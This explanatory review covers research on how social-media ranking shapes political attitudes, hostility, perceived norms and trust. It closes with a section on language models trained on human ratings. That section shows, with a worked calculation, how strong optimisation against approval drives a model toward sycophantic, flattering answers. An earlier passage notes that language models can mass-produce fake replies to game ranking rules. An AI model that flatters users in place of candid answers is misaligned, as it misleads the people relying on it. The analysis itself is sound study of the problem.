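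Clementson's argument also applies to remedies. If X adopted the threshold rule, publishers would learn to provoke replies, as some already do. Li and Gao think the rule would be hard to manipulate because written replies take more effort to fake than likes. That defence is weaker now that language models can write thousands of replies for very little money.

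## Effects on political attitudes and hostility between parties

Besides spreading false beliefs, ranking could change which issues people think are urgent, how they interpret the news, or how warmly they feel towards people who vote for the other side. The results of three field experiments seem to conflict. Facebook and Instagram users' attitudes didn't measurably change when researchers took away their ranked feeds in 2020. X users' opinions moved to the right when researchers switched ranking on in 2023. In 2024, X users felt warmer towards the other party when researchers showed them fewer hostile posts, and colder when they saw more.

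### Which parties gained reach on Twitter

The oldest large-scale evidence is about what people see. When Twitter began ranking its main timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure how ranking changed the reach of legislators' posts in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% means that the share of users reached by a party's posts was twice as large among those with ranked feeds as among those with chronological ones.

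Ranking amplified all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest left-wing one. The difference was greatest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

A politician's party made no significant difference to how much ranking amplified that politician individually. Ranking can still amplify one party as a whole more than another, because a party's reach is the number of different people its politicians reach, and politicians can share an audience. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach 100 different people each, and ranking doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, the party's total reach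 is still 200. If the other party's politicians reach separate groups, their party's total doubles to 400.

People in the chronological group still saw posts by users whose own feeds were ranked, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect. They couldn't say why the right gained more. The difference predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, so he can't have caused it.

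### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess and colleagues tested whether ranking changes attitudes, in the same partnership between Meta and outside academics that produced Nyhan and colleagues' study. The team recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds, then gave a random group a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

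The new feed changed what people saw on Facebook. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the content, and sources from the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. People also used both platforms less and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

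Tom Cunningham (tecunningham, 2023) calculated how much this rules out. The smallest change in affective polarization the experiment could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations (SD), and people answered the survey after six weeks on average. Affective polarization in the US grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 SD a year. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of that growth, and a chronological feed reversed it at the same pace, six weeks would have changed the average by only 0.003 SD, about a tenth of what the experiment could detect.

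Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed for a few weeks but don't change the feeds of that person's friends and family. Still, he doubts that social media is the main cause of US polarization. Polarization began growing decades before social media existed, between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and it hasn't risen consistently across other countries with the same platforms.

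### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had been changing the ranked feed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported that the company took emergency measures against misinformation after the election. Because of these measures, their comparison was partly with a feed that Facebook users didn't normally get.

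Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues attribute a considerable part of this difference to the measures, but a rough calculation suggests a smaller effect. A little over half of the experiment took place after election day. If the measures cut untrustworthy content by 24% during that time, as Bagchi and colleagues estimate, and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would otherwise have had about 32% less of it than the chronological one. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so this figure is only a guide, but Facebook's normal ranking probably did reduce such content compared with a chronological feed.

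*Science*, which had published the experiment, responded with an editorial, *Context matters in social media*. In it, Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote that research on social media is complicated and needs more attention. The journal didn't think a correction was warranted, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot (*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

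The dispute is mainly about exposure, and Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure attitudes, but it still matters for the null result. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, replacing it was a smaller change than it would normally have been. According to Iyer, Michael Wagner, whom the partnership appointed to observe its work, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

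### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that didn't need the platform's cooperation, because X lets users choose between its ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off.

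| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Change | Change when others switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

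The changes in the fourth column are statistically significant but imprecise, because they are based on only 1,206 people. The effect on priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the effect on views of the Trump investigations from 0.8 to 10.2. None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant.

The difference between switching ranking on and switching it off is better supported. When people switched ranking on, an index of all the questions about policy and news rose by 0.12 SD, meaning that answers became more conservative. The index also rose, by 0.02 SD, when people switched ranking off, whereas an opposite effect would have lowered it by 0.12 SD. The estimate for switching off comes from three times as many people, and its reported p-value implies that a fall of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely.

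Affective polarization and partisanship didn't change in either case. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues note that their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. People seem to have adopted more of one side's views on current questions without changing their party or liking their opponents less.

Most participants seem to have stuck to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, 89% were on their assigned feed when the researchers checked. The estimated effects on people who complied were very similar to the overall effects.

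#### What the ranked feed contained

The extension also saved the first 100 posts from each participant's two feeds, and a language model classified them. Per 100 posts, the ranked feed had about three more conservative posts, one more liberal post, six more posts by political activists and nine more from entertainment accounts than the chronological feed. It had about 15 fewer from news organisations. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one in both feeds. The political tilt was therefore modest, and smaller than the shift from news organisations to activists and entertainers.

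#### Why switching off didn't reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. People who switched ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to, so their chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's influence.

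The percentages in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched ranking on looked much like those who had used it all along. In the long-term group, 43.3% of priorities were Republican-leaning and 41.0% of people had a negative view of Zelensky. We would expect this similarity if ranking changes opinions fairly quickly and the change then lasts.

But the direct evidence on following is limited. The researchers could examine the followed accounts of only 556 people from the original chronological group, so a rise of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people.

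People who used the chronological feed in 2023 were also unusual, because they had chosen to leave the default. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on these traits, but they can't rule out the influence of differences they didn't measure. For example, someone who turns off an algorithm may care more about controlling what they read, and might react differently when they lose that control. Many of them had presumably used the ranked feed before, so the experiment would have measured the effect of returning to it rather than of using it for the first time.

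### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's ranking and changed only the position of posts that a language model had flagged. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

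The experiment, published in Science in 2025, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the summer of 2024. Three days of ordinary use were followed by seven days of changes. A browser extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra flagged posts that matched their own politics for others. Each version had its own control group. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

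| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger reported while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of change in US public opinion. Both estimates are only just statistically significant, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17 degrees. The results are more credible because two separate experiments gave effects in the expected directions. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

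The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that the first group lost roughly ten flagged posts in every 100 while the second gained only two or three. The inserted posts may have had more influence because they agreed with the reader, or the similarity may be chance. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but had faded by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody has shown that the warmer feelings lasted beyond then.

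The changes had no significant effect on time spent or on rates of liking and reposting. That is encouraging for platforms, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that removing hostility reduces engagement. For example, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group.

### Why the experiments gave different answers

| Study | Platform and date | Change to the feed | Outcome | Direction |
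|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | Ranked compared with chronological | Reach of parties' posts | Right gained more in 6 of 7 countries |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | Polarization, knowledge, turnout | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on | Opinions on policy and news | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking off | Opinions on policy and news | No detectable change |
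| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on or off | Affective polarization, partisanship | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | Warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | More hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | Colder |

Comparing similar tests removes much of the disagreement. Two experiments turned ranking off, on different platforms and in different years, and neither detected a change in attitudes. Two switched between ranked and chronological feeds and measured affective polarization, and neither changed it. Only Gauthier and colleagues turned ranking on for people who had not been using it.

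The effect on hostility that Piccardi and colleagues found still needs explaining. By Cunningham's figures, one SD of affective polarization in 1978 was about 23 degrees, so a shift of two degrees is roughly 0.09 SD. The Facebook experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size. But uncivil posts made up only about 3% of its participants' usual Facebook feeds, so cutting them by almost half removed one or two posts in every 100, compared with about ten in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. If the effect were proportional to the share of posts removed, Facebook users would have shifted by about 0.01 SD, which is too little to detect. The results for added posts give reason to doubt that the effect is proportional, but the difference in the share of posts removed is large.

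The amount of politics in a feed also matters. Political posts made up about 14% of what the Facebook control group saw in Guess and colleagues' study, and about half of what participants saw on X in Gauthier and colleagues' study. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it removed uncivil content but added content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have had opposite effects.

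Experiments that remove people from a platform altogether might help test the idea that the effect works through the accounts people follow, since they cut off those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. Cunningham shows that this result depends heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization, so it gives the idea little support.

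These experiments also leave the supply of posts unchanged. Clementson thinks this helps explain the mixed short-term findings. The argument applies as much to insults as to false stories.

### Engagement, the owner and the supply of posts

The engagement target can explain much of what X showed people in 2023. On average, posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and the ranked feed gave more space to entertainers and to activists from both sides. The target may also favour each user's own side. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias (2024)*, which used automated accounts on X during the 2024 election, found that left-leaning accounts saw their side's top voices about 37% more than politically balanced accounts did, and right-leaning accounts saw theirs about 30% more.

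Whether engagement favours hostility itself is less clear. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, ranking would spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts in general. However, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made the political posts people saw considerably angrier, which suggests that angry posts had an advantage over other political posts, at least in early 2023.

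The cause of the conservative tilt is harder to identify. A system that doesn't take party into account could produce it if right-leaning accounts posted more of the content that draws reactions. Efstratiou and colleagues found some evidence of this in the same early 2023 data, where 30% of a typical right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. The tilt also already existed in 2020, in several countries and under different owners, which again suggests that engagement or supply is the cause.

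Musk may have added to the difference in reach between right- and left-leaning accounts. He had replied to or reposted 99 right-leaning accounts in the data, about twice as many as expected if he had paid equal attention to all sides, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. Accounts he interacted with gained noticeably more reach from ranking. This could reflect special treatment, the ordinary effect of attention from the site's most prominent user, or a habit of replying to accounts that were already rising. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for Musk's attention and for agitating posts, so those factors don't explain the whole difference.

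Owners can change political content. Meta's emergency measures did so within weeks, and Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees say the company withdrew them for the sake of growth. To separate the effects of an owner's preferences from those of the engagement target on X, researchers would need to test whether liberal or conservative posts rank higher when both have the same predicted engagement for the same viewer. This would require the live model's predictions, and X hasn't published that model's parameters.

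## Effects on social norms and trust

Social norms are shared expectations about how people behave. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, about what most people do, from prescriptive norms, about what most people approve of. For example, someone can believe that insults are common on a platform and that nearly everyone there dislikes them. In the 2020 Facebook experiments, ranking did not change users' own political attitudes, but it could still change their beliefs about what other people do and approve of.

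Recommendation systems could affect social norms in two ways. Likes and shares might reward people for expressing outrage, so that they express more of it. People might also judge what is normal from a feed in which a few extreme accounts take up much of the space.

### Rewarding outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested the first idea on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The others, whom the researchers expected to be less political, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines flight. A tweet counted as moral outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and wanted to blame or punish someone. A classifier trained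 on 26,000 labelled tweets applied this definition about as reliably as human experts.

They then tested whether likes and shares for one day's outrage predicted more outrage on the next day the person tweeted, adjusting for how often the person tweeted, their number of followers and the response to their other tweets. They found a small effect. A user who normally got 5 likes or shares per tweet, and got 10 for an outraged one, would be expected to express 2–3% more outrage the next day. At that rate, someone who writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra for every 33 to 50 such days.

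Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network. They also found that feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer. If those people had already learned what earns likes, the daily figure would understate the effect of years of feedback. The result held when the researchers allowed for events that affected everyone on a given day, but because the data are observational, it could still partly reflect private causes, such as a two-day quarrel that drew attention on the first day.

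Two experiments with 120 people each give better evidence of cause. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. On their first turn, people who had just seen a feed of 75% outraged tweets chose the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while people who had seen only neutral tweets favoured the neutral one by nearly 2 to 1. Both groups then chose outrage more often as they received likes, and the second group, which had more to learn, changed faster.

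In the second experiment, the group that had seen neutral tweets earned more likes for choosing neutral tweets, and learned to choose them. People therefore seem to learn to post whatever earns approval, and a platform that rewarded neutral posts might get more of them. However, participants were told to maximise likes, and real users often have other reasons for posting.

None of these four studies varied the ranking, which determines how many people see a post and so how many can like it. If 1% of viewers like an outraged post, showing it to 1,000 people instead of 500 raises its likes from 5 to 10, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. That would produce the doubling in the Twitter example. The inference is reasonable, but a direct test would have to give some people's outraged posts more reach and then examine what those people wrote next. Outsiders couldn't do this on Twitter.

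### Mistaking a loud minority for a majority

The second route does not depend on anyone changing what they post. Suppose a network has 100 users, and three of them write 300 of its 1,000 posts. A reader who treats the posts as a sample of the users will conclude that 30% of users are like those three, when the true figure is 3%.

| How the feed treats the 1,000 posts | Share of what is seen that comes from the three | Overestimate |
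|---|---|---|
| Shows one post per author | 3% | None |
| Shows every post equally often | 30% | 10 times |
| Shows the three's posts twice as often as others | 46% | 15 times |

Most of the error in the bottom row comes from how much the three users post. A chronological feed also has a tenfold error, and ranking makes it 50% larger.

On real platforms, a small minority of users can write a large share of the content. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared public beliefs with data from Reddit, where 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments, toxic or not. In the first of three surveys, people guessed that 38% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments and that those accounts wrote 38% of the content. Their guess about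 the volume was close, but they overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of 12. They made a similar mistake about Facebook, guessing that 47% of users had shared false news when the true figure was 8.5%.

One would expect this pattern if people confuse the share of posts that are toxic with the share of users who write them, but there are reasons to doubt that feeds cause the confusion. Participants who spent more time on Reddit were no less accurate than the rest. Lee and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, because they hedge their guesses towards the middle. The size of the error also depends on the definition of toxicity. The 3.1% figure counts accounts with comments that the classifier predicted nine in ten people would find toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, 33.1% of accounts qualify, which is not far from the average guess of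 about 41% across the three surveys. Participants in the second survey understood the strict definition, since they could tell which comments met it, but they may still have had milder rudeness in mind when they guessed.

Readers can also misjudge individual posts. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they had felt when writing a tweet with how outraged other people judged them to be from the text. Observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. The effect was stronger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media, but this is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction.

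The researchers then built feeds out of tweets whose outrage observers had overestimated. People who read these feeds thought the network was angrier, more hostile to its opponents and more extreme than readers of a comparison feed did, and thought it more acceptable to express outrage there. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that an error had duplicated some observations in the first three of the five studies. All the reported effects remained after the correction. Carriere confirmed a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 2.51 for the difference in perceived collective outrage between the two feeds. The effect on how acceptable outrage seemed was 0.67.

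These experiments are good evidence that a skewed feed can distort beliefs about a group. They don't show how often real ranking produces such a feed, because the researchers picked the tweets. Readers may also be interpreting the tweets correctly, if the people who wrote them expressed more outrage than they felt. In an article carried by Nordot, Brady said the early data suggested that such exaggeration couldn't explain the whole effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate it from misreading.

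In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel (2026) draws on this research to argue that platforms amplify a small set of extreme voices, who then dominate discussion and mislead everyone else about public opinion. He likens social media to a funhouse mirror in reply to a Facebook vice-president who said in 2020 that the site held up a mirror to society.

Feeds may exaggerate how many people are hostile, but the hostility is real. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. The most hostile and like-minded networks magnified those events, but users not previously inclined to hostility also joined in. An international survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility*, found that people who are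 hostile online are also hostile face to face, and that a desire for status motivates them in both settings.

### The Bluesky experiment

Testing whether ranking itself distorts norms requires control over the ranking. Brady and ten colleagues had this control on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed for other users. They recruited 2,000 active US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They published the results in *Nature* in 2026 as a registered report, a format in which the journal reviews the plan before the results are known, so a null result is as likely to be published as any other.

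One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate the large platforms, and another was chronological. The third used a rule that the researchers call "diversified extremity", designed to reduce the influence of the most extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the rule ranks very frequent posters lower and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely.

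Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes the rule differently, as one that only made over-amplified accounts less prominent. In it, Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". If that is right, the fall in toxicity shows that a more representative feed is also calmer. But if the rule included a toxicity filter, the filter alone could be expected to reduce toxicity, so the fall wouldn't show this. A summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, describes such a filter, as the university does, so the second reading seems more likely.

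#### What people saw

Researchers classified almost 16% of about 20 million Bluesky posts as content about political groups, moral judgements or emotions, and 6% as toxic.

| Kind of post | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Group-related, moral and emotional content combined | +5.1% before the election, +23.1% after |
| Moral outrage | up to +79.2% after the election |
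| Political content | up to +57.3% after the election |
| Toxic content | +13% to +17% |
| Negative emotion | +7.6% to +14.7% |
| Positive emotion | −2.5% to −11.4% |

These are relative changes. If the chronological feed resembled Bluesky as a whole, a 23.1% increase would take posts with group-related, moral or emotional content from 16 to about 20 in every 100, and the increase in toxicity would take toxic posts from 6 to 7. The relative increase in outrage was much larger.

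The new rule cut the combined category by 6–7% compared with the engagement feed. If the same cut applied after the election, readers would still have seen about 15% more of this content than in the chronological feed, so the rule would have removed only about a third of what engagement ranking had added.

#### What people believed about each other

Every week, participants reported what they thought others in their network did, approved of and felt about each party. The engagement feed made their beliefs about what others approved of less accurate, by about 5 scale points. But the error went in a direction the researchers hadn't expected. People who saw more toxic posts thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it really was. (Brady's quoted remark in the university's news release, that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", means the reverse. Kellogg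 Insight and the summary of the paper both give the first version, so the quotation is probably a slip.)

This counts against a simple version of the sampling argument, in which people who see more of something conclude that it is accepted. Brady attributes it to the fights that usually accompany toxic posts, from which readers infer that people object. This explanation is plausible, though it was found after the fact. It fits the distinction between the two kinds of norm, since a reader can learn from the same fight that abuse is common and that people dislike it. If it is right, objecting in the replies is useful, even though it helps the original post spread.

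As expected, after the election, people with the engagement feed rated their network's dislike of the other party about 4.5 points higher than people with the chronological feed did, and its dislike of their own party about 3.5 points higher. Most of the difference therefore seems to reflect a belief that people dislike both parties more, and only about a point reflects a wider perceived gap between how much they dislike each party.

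The diversified feed helped people judge more accurately what others approved of, but had no significant effect on how much dislike they perceived. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the engagement feed, although they rated individual posts slightly less enjoyable.

#### What didn't change

None of the feeds significantly changed how much toxic, moral or emotional content participants posted, liked or shared. Exploratory tests detected no change in how extreme their views on issues were, and only small, non-significant rises in hostility between parties. Further analysis ruled out large effects on behaviour but not small ones.

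The result for behaviour is less informative than it sounds, because few participants engaged with toxic content under any feed. Only 13.6% ever did, and 5% of participants accounted for 75% of that engagement. In a sample of 2,000, that 5% is 100 people, or roughly 33 per feed. A change in their behaviour could matter a good deal to everyone who reads their posts and still barely show in the average for the nearly 700 people on each feed.

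The experiment also did not test the effect of rewarding outrage with likes. The feeds changed what participants saw, but not how other Bluesky users saw participants' posts. Nobody received more likes for outrage because of their assigned feed, so a null result here doesn't contradict the Twitter findings.

Bluesky's users lean left, and most had chosen a small network over a large one, so the results may not apply to Facebook or X. The effects were larger after the election, which suggests that ranking matters more when there is more anger to amplify, as one would expect from Rasmussen and Petersen's findings. The effects might have been very small in a politically quiet month.

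### Trust in other people

Someone who thinks their network is full of anger might also come to trust people less. Researchers usually measure general trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful with people. The best causal evidence on ranking comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 9,386 US adults on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, while a browser extension gave everyone else one of five alternatives that promoted or added constructive posts, or added news.

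Across the five alternatives combined, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to 17 in every 1,000 people moving from complete distrust to complete trust. The question's scale ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so the researchers must have reversed the answers to report an increase.

The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level, but there are reasons for caution. Trust was a secondary outcome in a study with ten primary ones. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effect on any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test by luck. Three of the primary outcomes did change, which is more than luck would usually produce, but the two most closely related to trust, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence, showed no significant effect. Only 3,739 people answered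 the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a change to the whole feed might have had a larger effect. Stray and colleagues compared their feeds with the platforms' existing ones, so the result suggests that some rankings are better for trust than the current ones. It doesn't show that the current ones have reduced trust compared with no ranking at all.

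Lee and colleagues' third survey, an experiment with 611 people, tested the effects of correcting false beliefs about other users. Half the participants learned how few Reddit accounts post toxic comments, and the rest read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the true figure felt more positive, saw less moral decline in the US, and understood better that other people also want less harmful content. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, their trust in human nature and their cynicism didn't change. One short correction may be too little to change a belief built up over a lifetime, but the result suggests that people can learn that trolls are rare without becoming more willing to trust strangers.

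### Trust in news media and political institutions

Ranked feeds might weaken trust in news organisations by showing people less of their work, or by showing it mainly through posts that attack it. Gauthier and colleagues found fewer posts from news organisations in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. This doesn't show whether the ranked feed affects trust, because people's trust in an outlet need not depend on how often they see it.

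One of the alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested added stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Participants didn't know significantly more about the news afterwards, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers suggest this may be because bad news is unpleasant to read, or because the added stories displaced posts people valued. They didn't measure trust in the outlets, which could have risen, fallen or stayed the same under either explanation.

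The nearest causal result on trust in political institutions also comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which switching ranking on made more people call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But that opinion is about specific investigations of one politician, and people who hold or reject it could either trust or distrust the courts and the federal government.

Broader claims rely on arguments about how recommendation systems could cause harm. Lerman attributes the erosion of trust and democratic norms to optimising for predictable reactions, and observes that this erosion has coincided with the spread of these systems. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Americans' trust in their federal government had already fallen steeply in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Ranking might also damage institutions indirectly by increasing hostility between parties. Stray and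 colleagues acknowledge, however, that researchers disagree about whether such hostility weakens support for democratic norms.

Causation may also run the other way, with bad institutions partly responsible for unpleasant feeds. The international survey that linked online and offline hostility found more online hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries. The survey is descriptive and can't establish a cause. Still, people in many of those countries use the same few platforms as everyone else, so differences in ranking are unlikely to explain the pattern.

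Surveys that compare heavy and light users of social media can't show whether ranking affects trust in institutions. Distrustful people may seek out different sources, and even if social media does affect trust, the cause could be the people on it, the adverts or the time taken from other things. Only an experiment that changes the ranking and then measures trust in newspapers, courts or parliaments would isolate the effect of ranking.

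### Trust in the platform and its algorithm

Users could have good reasons to distrust a feed that maximises something other than what they value, but their trust seems to depend partly on whether they can predict what it will do. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people trust algorithms more when they can predict them, then studies what makes a feed predictable.

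In one experiment, 1,250 people each saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without any explanation of the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well only when the rule used a concept they already knew, the concept was a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. Otherwise, they did little better than chance. People could predict even a complex algorithm, a large language model, when it ranked posts by a familiar idea, but they could not predict some very simple rules that counted words.

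By this standard, publishing the code of an engagement ranking does little for most users, because X's weighted total of so many different actions doesn't correspond to any everyday idea. Even attentive readers easily get it wrong, as the confusion in August 2026 over whether one report cancels 468 likes shows. A chronological feed is perfectly predictable, which may be part of its appeal to people who wouldn't enjoy its posts more than those in a ranked feed.

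The experiment measured prediction, not trust, so the link between the two depends on the earlier research. People can also trust a system because they misunderstand it. Epstein and colleagues found that X users believed the platform amplified values somewhat like their own when, on average, it did the opposite. Those users might have trusted it less if they could have predicted the ranking accurately.

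## When the system writes the content as well as selecting it

A feed can only rank what somebody has posted. If nobody has made a video that a viewer would watch to the end, the system can only show the nearest one available. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a new answer for each request, and related models generate images and video. Developers also train these models on people's reactions, so the optimisation target affects the content itself as well as who sees it.

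A rough calculation suggests that a system trained to write posts can reach much higher engagement scores than one that only selects them. Suppose posts' scores follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 posts will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so searching a thousand times as many posts gains only 1.7. Now suppose a model writes posts in pairs, and its developers retrain it until its average post scores as well as the better post in each pair used to. Each round raises the average by about 0.56 standard deviations, so after ten rounds the average post scores higher than the best of a million did at the start. This assumes that the posts stay as varied as before and that the score stays as easy to raise, which is unlikely to last. Even so, repeated training can take a system well outside the range where anyone has checked that the score reflects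 value.

### Training on human approval

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection, then train it on examples of good answers, and finally train it using ratings of its responses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, carries out this third stage. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

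People can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. They show people two answers to the same question, A and B, and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, such that

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, a model trained on those preferences scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers can also train a similar model.

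The developers then optimise the language model against these scores, usually with a penalty, β, for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose the model flattered people 10% of the time before this stage:

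| Penalty (β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 87% |

Two in five raters preferred the candid answer, but the most strongly optimised model hardly ever gives it. The reward model here predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, so better prediction wouldn't help.

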